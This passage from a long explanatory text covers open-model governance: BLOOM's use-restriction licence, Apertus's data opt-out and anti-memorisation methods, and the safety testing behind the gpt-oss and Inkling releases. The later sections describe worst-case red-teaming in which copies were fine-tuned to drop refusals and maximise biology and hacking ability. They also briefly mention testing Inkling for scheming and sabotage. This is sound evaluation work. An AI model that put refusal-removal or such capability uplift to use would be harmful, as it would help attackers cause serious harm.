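An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass, defame or impersonate people, spread false information to hurt someone, or generate personal information that could be used to harm an individual. They also may not use it to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discriminate against people for their behaviour, personality or legally protected characteristics, or manipulate people by exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability. The remaining items forbid publishing machine-written text without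 saying so, using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and using it in the justice system, policing, immigration or asylum cases, for example to predict who will commit a crime.

Some of these items forbid only harmful uses, while others forbid a whole field. The medical clause applies even to careful doctors. The clause on machine-written text applies "in any context", so posting a limerick by BLOOM without a label breaks the licence. One user described "a serious concern" about this clause in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion the organisers opened on Hugging Face. Broad bans are simpler to write and leave less to argue over, but people are likely to ignore rules that forbid harmless things. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a page about a later version of the licence for other models, tells anyone whose harmless use falls under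 a ban to contact whoever licensed the model to them.

The list reflects the worries of 2022. It covers discrimination, deception and unfair decisions, but has no specific clause on weapons, pathogens or malicious software. Only the general ban on breaking the law could cover those. Some later licences added clauses on weapons and malware.

### How the restrictions pass to other models

The licence's restrictions apply to BLOOM and its derivatives, which include fine-tuned copies and new models trained on BLOOM's output to behave like it. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and sells the result to a bank, the company must put the restrictions into its contract with the bank, and the bank must require its own users to follow them.

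A company that builds on BLOOM must pass on the licence's prohibitions, but it can otherwise set its own terms, keep its version private and charge for it. This differs from the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence whose users must pass on the freedom to study, change and share a program.

It is much less clear who can act on a violation. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about software licences, examined the general version of the licence, whose key wording matches BLOOM's. Mitchell points out that it requires developers to make the restrictions "enforceable" without specifying who can enforce them or whether developers ever have to. If someone used a modified model to harass a stranger, Mitchell couldn't tell whether the stranger, the company that modified the model, or BigScience could sue.

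BLOOM's licence is also hard to enforce because it is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", who were over a thousand volunteers without a legal entity. Some of them, or an institution with rights in the model, would have to bring and pay for any lawsuit. Paragraph 7 doesn't help much, because nobody can remotely restrict a copy of the weights running on someone else's computer.

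Mitchell says a stronger licence would clearly bind every user, oblige developers to act against violations and report them to the original authors, and let victims enforce the rules themselves. By comparison, Mitchell finds the existing text "more acknowledgment than battle cry", but also thinks a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well against people who can be found and have something to lose. Hospitals and banks fit that description far better than anonymous harassers do. A licence like BLOOM's is therefore most likely to deter respectable organisations from careless uses, such as screening asylum claims with a model that was never tested for it.

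### Adoption and enforcement since 2022

Many developers adopted licences of this kind. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licences on Hugging Face in January 2024. Of the 174,163 model repositories (the pages where developers store and share a model) that had a licence, 24.0% used a RAIL licence, second to the permissive Apache licence at 38.1%. The number of repositories using RAIL licences grew from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024. RAIL licences ranked fourth by number of downloads.

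The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a RAIL licence, which required anyone publishing a modified version to keep its restrictions, and thousands of people published such versions. Text-to-image models were the most common type under such licences. Much of the growth in these licences therefore came from restrictions passing automatically from one popular model to the models derived from it, so the growth is weak evidence of how many developers would have chosen the restrictions freely.

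*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1.7 million models as of May 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had RAIL licences, which the paper now defined to include any licence with behavioural-use clauses, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The number of models with RAIL licences had nearly doubled since January 2024, to about 79,000, while their share had halved. The paper describes this as increasing adoption, which is true only of the number. Several of its authors helped to develop these licences and are hardly neutral about them, but that doesn't make their figures less reliable.

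Some prominent developers have also moved away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied them to its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI removed them from its Dolma training data, which allowed it to publish the OLMo models under Apache. Stability AI changed its position on Stable Diffusion more than once and ended up with restrictions again. The more recent figure from Chae and colleagues, about a fifth of the most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026, includes acceptable-use policies as well as licences, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

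There is far less evidence on whether anyone complies with the licences. The 2025 paper says that courts had not tested these clauses and that tools for tracking violations were "severely lacking". Existing software can scan a product's code and detect a restricted model, but it can't show how people use it. For example, it could find BLOOM on a company's server but not show whether the company was translating menus or sorting job applicants. McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for complaints and hidden marks in a model or its output that would help to identify it. They warn that without such tools people may become cynical about the licences, and smaller developers would have reason to be cynical first because they can't afford to investigate violations.

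### Whether a restricted model is open

BLOOM isn't open source as the Open Source Initiative defines the term, because its licence restricts how the model can be used. The licence's supporters don't really dispute this, and McDuff and colleagues keep RAIL and open-source licences in separate categories. BigCode, explaining its own version of the licence, says the "open" in OpenRAIL refers to free access, reuse and redistribution. In September 2022, Open Future's *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL, and openness of AI* described BLOOM and Stable Diffusion as the start of a new approach to open licensing that challenged established ideas of what "open" means.

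The practical objections matter more than the label. Programmers who use open-source software don't need to ask whether a particular use is allowed, but under a behavioural-use licence they have to read a list of restrictions and interpret phrases such as "otherwise harass". The lists also differ, and a product built from two restricted models will usually have to follow the stricter rules of each. McDuff and colleagues note that a component under the GPL may rule out a RAIL licence. They propose standard clauses to reduce the confusion, while still allowing additions for fields such as medicine.

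Supporters reply that the alternative was often no release at all. According to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers worried about misuse had few options apart from closing access before these licences existed. If a developer would otherwise have kept a model private, a release with 13 restrictions gives researchers much more than they would have had. But if the developer would have published the model anyway, the restrictions only limit what people can do with it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used such licences, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how people would use it. That supports the reply a little, but interviews with four people who had all chosen the licence can't show what most developers would have done without it.

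The licence is easiest to defend as a public statement of which uses a model is unfit for, and it has some legal force against organisations that care about honouring contracts. It can't protect against people who intend harm, because they can ignore it at almost no risk.

### Two projects with the same roots

On the date of BigScience's licence, a team at Hugging Face published a charter for a project on multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022) says the team set its principles at the start of the project to build them into the whole research process and to get criticism early enough to act on it. Researchers and engineers at the company wrote the charter with help from outside experts, so they did not need months of negotiation among a thousand volunteers.

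This charter's values are much like BigScience's: be transparent, share reproducible work, be fair, be self-critical and give credit. It lists uses the team wanted to prevent, including harassment and careless use in medicine, law, finance and immigration. It states that its values can conflict, for example when privacy is a reason against sharing a dataset, and leaves such conflicts to case-by-case judgement. Like BigScience's charter, it contains no condition that would stop the project.

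BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, made a smaller promise that people could check. It built models that write computer code and gathered their training data in a public collection called The Stack. Programmers could use an online tool to see whether the collection included their code and ask for its removal. Before training StarCoder, its best-known model, in 2023, BigCode removed the code of those who had asked. It also chose code under permissive licences, whereas BLOOM's code was selected partly by accident. Laurençon and colleagues report that a bug in their software left only code under GPL licences.

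An opt-out is weaker than consent because it puts the work on the programmer, and many programmers never heard of The Stack. Someone who asked after training could have their code removed from later versions of the collection, but not from the trained model. BigCode could honor opt-outs because public code usually sits under a named account, which let it check who was asking and find all their code. It is much harder to identify who wrote an old web page, though the developers of the Swiss model Apertus later found a way to apply opt-outs to web text.

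BigCode also wrote a clearer licence. It makes obeying the use restrictions "a condition to the grants", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences. A user who breaks the restrictions may therefore lose permission to use the model, and the owner could sue for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The infringement claim depends on whether copyright protects a model's weights, and McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still uncertain how copyright rules apply to AI systems.

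## Apertus and the cost of applying data rules before training

BigScience trained BLOOM partly on a web crawl, with no practical way to ask the pages' authors for permission. Three years later, a group of Swiss public institutions built a model mostly from web crawls, but first removed pages from sites whose owners had told AI companies not to crawl them. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed the model together as the Swiss AI Initiative and named it Apertus, Latin for "open". They launched it in September 2025, as Allen (2025) reported in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*.

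Apertus is fully open and comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English, according to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025). The team also published the weights, the training code and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

The Apertus team applied its rules to the data before training because anyone who downloads the model can remove safeguards added later. The team made little effort to stop users from tricking the model into answering harmful requests, and left that to whoever builds a product with it.

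### Honouring opt-outs on old pages

A website owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that web crawlers may visit, but crawlers can ignore it. Since mid-2023, many owners have added rules against AI companies' crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. But most collections of web text include pages copied years earlier, and developers who respect robots.txt usually follow the version in place when the page was copied. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2024 could still have its 2016 articles in a new model's training data.

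The Apertus team applied the newer instructions to the old copies:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two public crawl collections, one English and one multilingual, and took the top million from each.
2. It fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025.
3. It looked for a block on any of 11 named AI crawlers, or on crawlers in general.
4. If it found one, it deleted everything from that site, going back to 2013.

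This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

Unlike BigCode's opt-out, the rule could protect owners who had never heard of the project. If a site owner had blocked only OpenAI, Apertus excluded the site too. The rule is weak in other respects. The team assumed permission when it had no record of a block, so it kept text from sites that had gone offline and from sites too small to make the top million. An owner who added a block in February 2025 was too late for this version.

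### Personal details and abusive text

To protect privacy, the team's software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It did not search for names or street addresses, which are harder to recognise by pattern. The team did not use the software on mathematical text or code, where it produced too many false positives.

To remove abusive text, the team trained a classifier for each of nine languages, scored the documents and dropped the worst 5% in each language. This removes the same share from a language whether abusive text is rare or common in it. The team also exempted two English collections of educational pages, reasoning that their makers had already filtered them. Those collections supplied all the general English web pages in the first and last stages of pre-training. The other languages, about 1,800 of them, had no toxicity filter, so "toxicity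 filtering" covers much less of Apertus's training data than the term suggests. None of these rules targeted dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, which other developers have tried to filter out.

### Training the model not to recite

A model that recites its training data can infringe copyright as well as privacy, so the Apertus team used a method called goldfish loss to prevent it. In ordinary training an algorithm corrects the model's prediction of every token, but with goldfish loss it skips about one token in 50. Training then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

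L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens).

P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the algorithm skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses a skipped token as context for the next one, but it isn't trained to produce the skipped token.

The team chose which tokens to skip using a fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens, so identical copies of a passage always have gaps in the same places. If the choice were random, the model could learn from a second copy the token it had missed in the first. When the model starts to reproduce a passage, it soon reaches a token it was not trained to predict there. If it predicts the wrong one, the rest of its output tends to diverge from the original.

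The team tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and compared the continuation with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the 70-billion-parameter model, passages planted 128 times scored 0.180 and passages it had never seen scored 0.175, so repetition made almost no difference.

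Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks. One changed token is enough to move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another.

Few people would object to a model reciting the Bible, but the same weakness presumably applies to a news story that hundreds of sites reprint with small changes. Removing the publisher's site from the training data doesn't remove those reprints.

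### Text written by other models

The team was stricter about the examples it used in post-training, rejecting datasets whose licences forbid commercial use or require adaptations to be shared on the same terms. But to teach the model which answers people prefer, it used answers written by Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not published their training data. A Qwen model also graded answers to controversial questions against the Swiss AI Charter, the project's 11 principles for how a chatbot should behave.

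Because of this text, nobody can trace everything Apertus learned back to a permitted source, though the amount is tiny compared with 15 trillion tokens and a model's answer isn't a copied web page.

### How Apertus compared with other models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished model with others available at the time, including OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The scores are average percentages.

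| Type of test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Tests not used during development | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 |

Apertus was well behind the two open-weight models of its size, especially in coding, mathematics and reasoning. It did better with small languages. For example, it translated Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama did. The tests covered 94 languages, so there is little evidence about how well it handles the other 1,700.

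The data rules are not the only likely cause of the gap. Most of the competitors had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and coding, but Apertus did not. The team also suspects that it set the larger model's learning rate (the size of each correction) too low, but it had no time to check. Full openness does not explain the gap, since OLMo 2 is also fully open and won four of the five comparisons with less than half as many parameters.

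Scores from before post-training are slightly better evidence. At that stage, Apertus matched Llama 3.1 70B on general language understanding (67.5 to 67.3) but trailed it on factual knowledge (58.9 to 66.7). Even that gap could reflect how much of the training was in languages other than English.

To measure how its licence rule for post-training data affected performance, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on a popular set of examples, with and without the ones the rule excluded. The technical report lists the average drop in scores as 5.8%, but the figures it cites for this come from a single test of social bias. Averaging all 13 scores gives a drop of 6.6%.

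Nearly all of that loss comes from one general-knowledge exam, MMLU, which the team marked in two ways. The score fell from 51.3% to 25.3% under the stricter marking and from 53.8% to 39.1% under the looser one. The other 11 scores, taken together, didn't change. Because the size of the drop depends so much on the marking, some of it probably comes from how the model presents its answers rather than from a loss of knowledge.

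### Training with and without opted-out sites

To measure how much honoring opt-outs lowers a model's performance, researchers need two models that differ only in whether their training data excludes the opted-out content. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained such models for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* and called the difference in their scores the data compliance gap. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had a reason to want a small gap, but the design is straightforward and they reported the results that were unfavorable to them.

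In the first experiment, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Restricting the data to permitted sites made almost no difference to general knowledge. The model trained on all the pages averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the one trained only on permitted sites averaged 42.8%. That lead comes from a single test of common-sense reasoning. On the other nine, the model trained on permitted sites was about 0.3 points behind.

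The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, to simulate the whole industry opting out. The average was 42.6%. In a separate test of factual knowledge, however, models trained on permitted data were worse with facts from tables and lists, and easier to fool with subtly altered statements.

The rule caused little loss of knowledge partly because it removed less than it seems to. Fan and colleagues searched the data for 50-word passages that matched *New York Times* articles. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing one by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. These copies help developers preserve knowledge, but they also keep the newspaper's text in the training data.

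In the second experiment, the researchers took models trained on permitted text and, for the last part of training, put back the opted-out sites from one specialist field at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, restoring medical sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, had no clear effect on tests in those fields.

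Fan and colleagues conclude that opt-outs by major publishers hurt performance in medicine. But the restored medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of restoring more text. Medicine may well be more vulnerable to opt-outs than other subjects, because a few publishers hold so much of the good medical writing.

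The medical text helped when it was added late in training, so a hospital group could remedy the gap by paying publishers for their journals and then training a model like Apertus further on them.

### Using only openly licensed text

An opt-out rule lets a developer use anything the owner hasn't refused, while a stricter rule would allow only material that the owner has released for reuse or that copyright no longer covers. EleutherAI tried the stricter rule with a large group of partners, including Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild GPT-2 in 2019. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text.

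The group trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this collection, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which took similar amounts of computing power to train. That is impressive under such a strict rule, and it undercuts the claim that nobody can build a useful model without unlicensed text. But Llama 2 was almost two years old by then, and developers were training on far more data. Apertus used more than seven times as much text as the model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

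### Why larger models might lose more

Fan and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for bigger models. Large models memorise more, and faster, so they can learn from a document that would barely affect a small model, and leaving that document out can therefore harm their performance more. The small models also couldn't reason well enough for a proper test of mathematics, so the study could have missed a gap there.

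The supply of text is probably just as important. The models in the first experiment used 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the roughly 4.5 trillion that remained after filtering. A developer that needs so little can easily spare the 8% that owners have withdrawn, but a company that already trains on all the good text it can find would have to train on less.

The experiments also compared permitted web pages with a fuller set. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material. If a competitor uses pirated books, its advantage over Apertus could be larger than Fan and colleagues measured. Their data reflects opt-outs as of January 2025, so the disadvantage of complying could grow as more owners opt out.

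### Whether public projects can afford the rules

Critics can fairly object that rules like these bind only the developers who adopt them. A public project gives up data while less scrupulous companies keep it, people choose the stronger model, and the work of owners who opted out is used anyway. Apertus's first year gives some support to this objection. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive. That download total is not much more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets in a month.

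The measurements suggest that the opt-out rule explains little of this gap. The Swiss AI Initiative's next steps fit that reading, because it kept the rule and tried to catch up by improving the training. *PHOENIQS macht Apertus 1.5 verfügbar* (2026), a company press release from July, announced that a new version was available. According to the initiative, Apertus 1.5 can take in more than text, and it adds reasoning, a longer context and better instruction following. The initiative still lists respect for opt-outs among its methods.

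Defenders of Apertus can also reply that a lawful model open to inspection serves a different purpose from the most capable one. A government office may care more about where a model's training text came from than about its score in mathematics. The Swiss AI Initiative says it built Apertus to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and lists a fine-tuned version for in-house translation in Ticino, a Swiss canton. This reply is good for translation, where a decent model is enough, but much weaker for medicine, where a doctor with a hard diagnosis needs the best answer available and where Fan and colleagues found the clearest loss.

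The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also values inspection, but its main promise is to be "open first", which means publishing data, code and documentation along with its models. This is the first principle listed in Ai2's *Research principles*, which also state that AI must be developed safely and responsibly. In *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), Ai2 argued that fixes to closed models tend to act like "band-aids" because companies patch one narrow behaviour at a time, and that faults should be found and fixed in public.

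With OLMo, this allowed researchers at the company Goodfire to change one part of the training process at a time and compare each result with the official model, as Ai2 describes. They could then see which part caused a behaviour.

The Swiss rules limit what data the model is trained on, whereas Ai2's principle applies to what it publishes. Outsiders can check both promises. A site owner can run the Apertus scripts to see whether the team excluded the site's pages. If it didn't, the owner has good evidence for a complaint, but the team can correct the mistake only in the next version.

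## Worst-case testing before the release of gpt-oss and Inkling

The Apertus team set its rules before training, whereas OpenAI ran its main safety tests on gpt-oss near the end of development, after announcing that it would publish the weights. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the model. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, a figure that means little once someone has removed the refusals.

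### Two delays in the summer of 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight language model, its first since the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In June he postponed the launch until later in the summer, saying the researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He didn't know how long that would take.

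OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It came in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI did its worst-case testing on the larger model.

Three weeks is short compared with the nine months OpenAI spent on GPT-2 in 2019, but this time the task was better defined. The company had to find out whether an attacker could push the model past a danger level already listed in its safety framework.

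### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

OpenAI's researchers trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not publish the copies.

The imagined attacker had skilled engineers, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This scenario leaves out some plausible routes to harm. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. An attacker could build on the published model without paying for that training.

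The researchers compared the retrained copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to test whether gpt-oss was too dangerous by a fixed standard. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the danger level that matters most in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the copies with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate how much danger gpt-oss would add to that already posed by open models.

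The fixed standard offered limited reassurance because o3 was itself close to High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper by Wallace and colleagues give these results for the retrained copies.

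| Test | Human score for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (a strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both |
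| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (a strong expert) | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | None | Solved none unaided |

The biology copy was good at answering written questions but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice following laboratory instructions would probably need the most help with failed experiments, so OpenAI had some reason to give extra weight to tests of this skill.

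Wallace and colleagues found that the copy scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it scored a point higher. In the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the copy did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The results support a rating below High, but only narrowly, since o3 was close to the High threshold.

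The result for cybersecurity was clearer. Extra training hardly improved the model, which mostly failed for general reasons such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on good ideas too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of software for flaws, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

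OpenAI had roughly halved several collections of biology text in its training data, but this had no clear effect on the scores.

The study could have understated or overstated the risk of releasing gpt-oss. A real attacker with better data or tools might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the tests suggested. But OpenAI didn't retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what those models could do.

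### Who reviewed the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For instance, it added training examples on finding faults in laboratory procedures and built a new test that models couldn't pass by remembering material from the internet.

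These changes improved the study, but the reviewers' role was narrow, and OpenAI alone decided what to do with the evidence. OpenAI told them it would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had it remove a reference to an early draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. METR also says it did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

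### What would have counted as failing

A High rating would have counted as a failure, but outsiders don't know what scores would have led to that rating. METR asked for clear criteria and marked the request as urgent. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results along with threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

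This matters because the rating depended so heavily on ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it only partly reflects real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not. That may well have been right, but without knowing the thresholds, readers can't tell whether a few more points on ProtocolQA would have changed the rating.

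OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models, asking whether it would "significantly advance" what open models could do in biology, but again published no number to define "significantly".

OpenAI's framework commits it to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a High rating should have meant keeping the weights private. The framework therefore implied a promise to withhold gpt-oss if it rated High, but OpenAI had not publicly tied that promise to any score that outsiders could check. Altman's open-ended delay is some evidence that the company was prepared to wait for the test results, but it doesn't show what the company would have done about a bad result.

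### Inkling and the most open option

A year later, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, faced the same decision. The company's *Inkling* (2026) announced its first open-weight model on 15 July. The model, also called Inkling, has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of its training used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

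The company explained its approach on 31 July in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own staff tested the model's dangerous knowledge and its willingness to help with misuse, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, including ones about suicide and eating disorders.
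- FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done for its model. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

Outsiders can check less of this than they could with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives that conclusion without scores for biology, chemistry or hacking, and the safety scores it does include are for the model as released. On one set of adversarial requests, for example, Inkling scored 78.0%, the highest of the six open models listed. Such scores are useful to a company building a chatbot, but they don't measure the worst case. Thinking Machines did test a wider range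 of harms than OpenAI's worst-case study did, including harm to people in distress, which can happen without an attacker.

The policy is to release models in steps, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". The company might first offer the model through its own monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights once it has evidence that this is safe. Security teams can use the earlier steps to prepare. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough later, after people have repaired the systems it could attack.

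The company explains why it would not publish everything by pointing to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company doesn't claim to know whether giving everyone such a model would help defenders or attackers more.

The company explained the policy 16 days after publishing Inkling's weights and a day after releasing a second model, Inkling-Small, so it was not an advance commitment for Inkling. For Inkling-Small, the company had said beforehand that it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios. It never stated how much added risk would count as "material", so neither model had a published threshold for failing.

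A third model was the first to which the policy applied in advance. On 5 November, Thinking Machines Lab offered the model through its own service while keeping the weights closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testing. This is a real staged release, but the company announced the date before the testers had finished, so it evidently expected the model to pass. A week might be long enough to find an obvious problem, but it is probably too short to fix one.

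### When every release adds only a little

Both companies justified release by its low marginal risk compared with existing models, but that comparison can change as new models come out during testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained copy generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out in July, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced open models significantly in biology.

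A developer that waits for a rival to publish first will therefore find the test easier to pass. If every developer uses this test, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest.

Small additions to risk also accumulate. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the total risk by 2%, and any increase up to 5% counts as little added risk. Each release passes, but together they raise the risk by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.219). After 35 such releases, the risk has doubled. If the developers had measured each release against the starting point instead of the previous model, the third would have failed, because the total risk would have been 6.1% higher by then.

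Nobody can measure total risk that finely, which makes the problem worse. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so if a model's true ability is 40% and it answers each question once, chance alone will put its score between about 31% and 49% in 19 tests out of 20. Asking several models the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a developer could still easily miss a real improvement of two percentage points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results are uncertain by several points.

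The model cards for gpt-oss and Inkling show how far the comparison moved in less than a year. These are scores for general ability.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Best open model compared with Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) |
| Very hard expert questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) |
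| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Inkling was behind the best open models of its day on all three tests, so it could add little by that standard. But it scored twice as high as gpt-oss on the hardest questions. These scores measure general ability rather than danger, so they don't prove that the risk doubled or even rose. They do show that two models can each add little to the open models of their day, even when open models improve a lot between the two releases.

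Both companies recognised that comparison alone isn't enough. Thinking Machines called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Ease of use can matter a good deal. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory in its compressed form, while Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 180 for Inkling-Small. Comparing their scores on a general index of ability, 41 for Inkling and 40 for Inkling-Small, would not show that many more people can afford to run the smaller model.

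These extra questions catch risks that test scores miss, but they don't solve the problem of accumulation, because the company still compares each model with what is already available. Wallace and colleagues come closer to solving it by recommending that absolute risk be considered as well, since a series of open releases could reach a high level of risk without any obvious jump. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit, because it doesn't move when a competitor publishes a stronger model. It would work better if people outside the company knew where the threshold was set.

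Thinking Machines is interested in defences, which could also keep small increases in risk from adding up. If each release adds 2% to the total risk and defenders cut it by 2% before the next, the total is almost unchanged after ten releases. A developer that relied on this would need evidence that defences were improving that quickly, and would have to slow down if they weren't.

### Whether withholding one model would help

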